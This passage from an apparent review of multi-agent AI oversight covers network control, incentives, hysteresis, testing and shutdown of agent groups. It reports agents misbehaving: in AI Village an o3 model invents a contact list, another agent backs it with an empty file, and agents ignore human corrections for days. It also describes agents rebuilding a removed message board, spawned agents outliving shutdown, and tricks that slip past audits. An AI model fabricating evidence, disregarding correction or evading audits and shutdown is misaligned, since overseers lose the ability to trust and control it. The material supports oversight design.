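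Members without a preference can keep a stubborn minority from deciding for the group. In *Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups*, Couzin, Ioannou and colleagues (2011) trained six golden shiners to swim to a blue target and five to swim to a yellow one, a colour the species already prefers. When the shoal had no untrained fish, the yellow minority usually decided where it went. The majority got its way more often when five untrained fish were added, and more often still with ten. In the paper's simulations, this effect weakened again when there were very many uninformed members.

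According to the researchers, uninformed members restrain any strong minority, whatever the merit of its view. They would help against five saboteurs, but they would also help six mistaken agents outvote five that had found a serious flaw. Copies of a language model may not work as neutral members anyway, because they often share a preference.

The position of committed members matters too. In Raineri and colleagues' model, an agent takes up a new action when the following sum is above zero:

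weight on actions × average action of its contacts + weight on opinions × average opinion of its contacts.

The old action and full support for it are scored as −1, and the new action and full support for it as +1. An agent with five equally influential contacts will switch to the new action if three of them are committed supporters of it. The same three supporters may convert nobody if each is connected to different agents.

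A broadcast can sometimes steer a group without any committed members. Suppose it persuades all of an agent's contacts before any of them has acted. With a weight of 0.5 on actions and 0.67 on opinions, the sum is 0.67 − 0.5 = 0.17, which is positive, so the agent switches. If the weight on actions were 0.8, the sum would be −0.13 and the agent would wait for others to act first.

### Finding the members that control a network

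Network control theory seems to offer a general way to choose which members to influence. In *Controllability of complex networks*, Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011) developed a method for finding *driver nodes*, the members that an outside controller must influence to guide the whole network. They found that sparse, uneven networks are the hardest to control and that driver nodes tend not to be the best-connected members.

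For example, suppose one hub influences four followers, and no member changes unless influenced. A controller that acts only on the hub can move the followers together but can't set them to different values. Controlling each member separately takes four inputs, one for the hub and one each for three of the followers. In a chain of five members, each influencing the next, one input to the first member is enough.

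Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, object that these counts depend on the assumption that members never change by themselves. Let one input u act on two members that drift back towards zero at rates p and q:

rate of change of x = −px + u

rate of change of y = −qy + u.

If both rates are zero, the gap between x and y never changes. If the rates differ, the controller can in principle bring x and y to any pair of values by varying u over time. Cowan and colleagues prove that, with almost any such linear drift, a single input connected to the right members can control any network. They consider this conclusion mathematically true but impractical. With rates of 1 and 1.01, for instance, opening a gap of 1 within one unit of time requires pushing both members above 100.

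Real groups also tend to be nonlinear, with tipping points that linear theory leaves out. Jiang and Lai (2019), in *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, tested how well maintaining a single pollinator species could restore plant-pollinator networks that had collapsed past a tipping point. Well-connected species generally worked best, although linear theory favoured poorly connected ones. In a yeast gene network, some genes that appeared in more than 80 per cent of the theory's smallest control sets could not restore the network.

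*Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics* (Gates, 2015) reports that methods based only on a network's structure can both underestimate and overestimate how many members a controller needs, so a diagram of which agents exchange messages is not enough to identify the influential ones. Network control theory also deals with bringing every member to any chosen state, whereas an operator usually wants only to move the group away from one harmful option. That may take far fewer inputs, and the most direct way to find out is to influence different members in test runs and observe how the group responds.

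### Changing the measure the group tries to raise

Incentives can move a whole group without special members. In De Marzo and colleagues' model, an incentive for option A has the same effect as a larger bias h. The group stuck on B has a bias of 0.2 towards A, and a group can't stay stuck on B once the bias exceeds 0.27, so an incentive slightly larger than 0.07 would move it to A. The operator could then withdraw the incentive and the group would stay with A.

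If the agents instead had a bias of 0.2 against A, the incentive would have to exceed 0.47. The group could stay with A after the incentive ended, but only in a metastable state that a large disturbance could overturn.

Incentives work only as well as the measure they are based on. Suppose a trick scores 10 points and an honest solution scores 6. If an auditor checks a random share of entries and gives every trick it finds a zero, the honest solution scores higher on average once that share exceeds 40 per cent. If each trick found also loses 10 points, the share only has to exceed 20 per cent. This assumes that the audit always recognises the trick. A group that shares its results can search for a version the auditor misses, and that version will then spread as fast as the first.

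Hyland and colleagues suggest using voting, markets and reputation systems to align each agent's incentives with the goals of the whole system. They acknowledge that these mechanisms are vulnerable to collusion, fake identities and manipulated reputations. Reid and colleagues recommend checking the final output against the user's original request, in addition to each agent's part.

### Why removing the cause may not be enough

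A group can keep a harmful choice after the agents that caused it have left, as the earlier examples of hysteresis showed. Adding stubborn agents to reverse the choice does not always work either. In Flint and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek populations that had agreed on one word switched to another without any stubborn agents, but no number of stubborn agents could directly switch them back.

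A group may still be able to return indirectly. Flint and colleagues found cases in which a group that could not move directly from one word to another could do so through a third. Such a route can also require fewer stubborn agents at any one time. However, fewer than 10 per cent of routes with one intermediate word needed fewer stubborn agents in total than the direct change. The group may also get stuck on the intermediate word, and attackers can use the same routes.

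Shared records can also preserve an error. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in AI Village, a public experiment in which models from different companies work together. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. Mixing models did not prevent the error, and correcting the original claim was not enough because the file and the agents' memories still supported it.

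Removing a channel has a similar weakness if the agents still have a reason to communicate. After OpenAI cleared one message board, new agents built another within days. An operator can use that time to remove the reason to communicate, for example by withdrawing impossible tasks.

Removing a coordinator may also help only temporarily, because another agent can take over the role if the work still needs coordinating. It can still be worthwhile because it can disperse influence. Hemmatian and colleagues report that connected groups reliably reach agreement, but that their agreement tracks the truth only when influence is sufficiently dispersed. That benefit will be lost if the operator lets one replacement become equally dominant.

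### Testing the group and assigning responsibility

Tests of individual agents can't show whether these interventions work. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the complete system in a closed environment, starting with few agents and few permitted actions and adding more as confidence grows. The size of the test group matters because tipping points can shift as a population grows. Flint and colleagues found that tipping points stabilise above a certain population size, which differs between models and choices. A developer could keep doubling the number of agents until the results stop changing, then test at the planned size as well.

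Developers should also introduce faults deliberately. Reid and colleagues' examples include missing agents, corrupted results and tools that contradict one another. They then measure whether the group stops the fault from spreading, amplifies it or recovers. Each test needs many repeats, which becomes expensive for large groups.

Useful group-level measures include the share of agents that favour the leading option, the number of independent tests that support it and the time the group takes to abandon it after a correction. Reid and colleagues note that existing tests of conformity measure how easily agents adopt a wrong answer but not how firmly they then hold it. A developer could measure this by planting a harmless false belief, correcting it and timing how long the agents take to drop it. In AI Village, such a test might have revealed the problem before the agents lost four days.

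Someone must also have the authority to act on the results. Reid and colleagues recommend linking every agent to a named person who is accountable for it. Those links may not settle who is responsible when a group fails, because many actions that were each reasonable can together cause harm. They therefore suggest assigning responsibility to particular roles in advance instead of relying on an investigation to find one decisive mistake.

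The person in charge must be able to stop the whole group. An agent may have started others that keep running after it shuts down, so Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown order to them. They also suggest time limits for each agent and a cap on how many can run at once. These measures are easiest to apply when one organisation controls every agent. Organisations that share a system need to agree on them beforehand, and on the open internet no central authority can enforce them.
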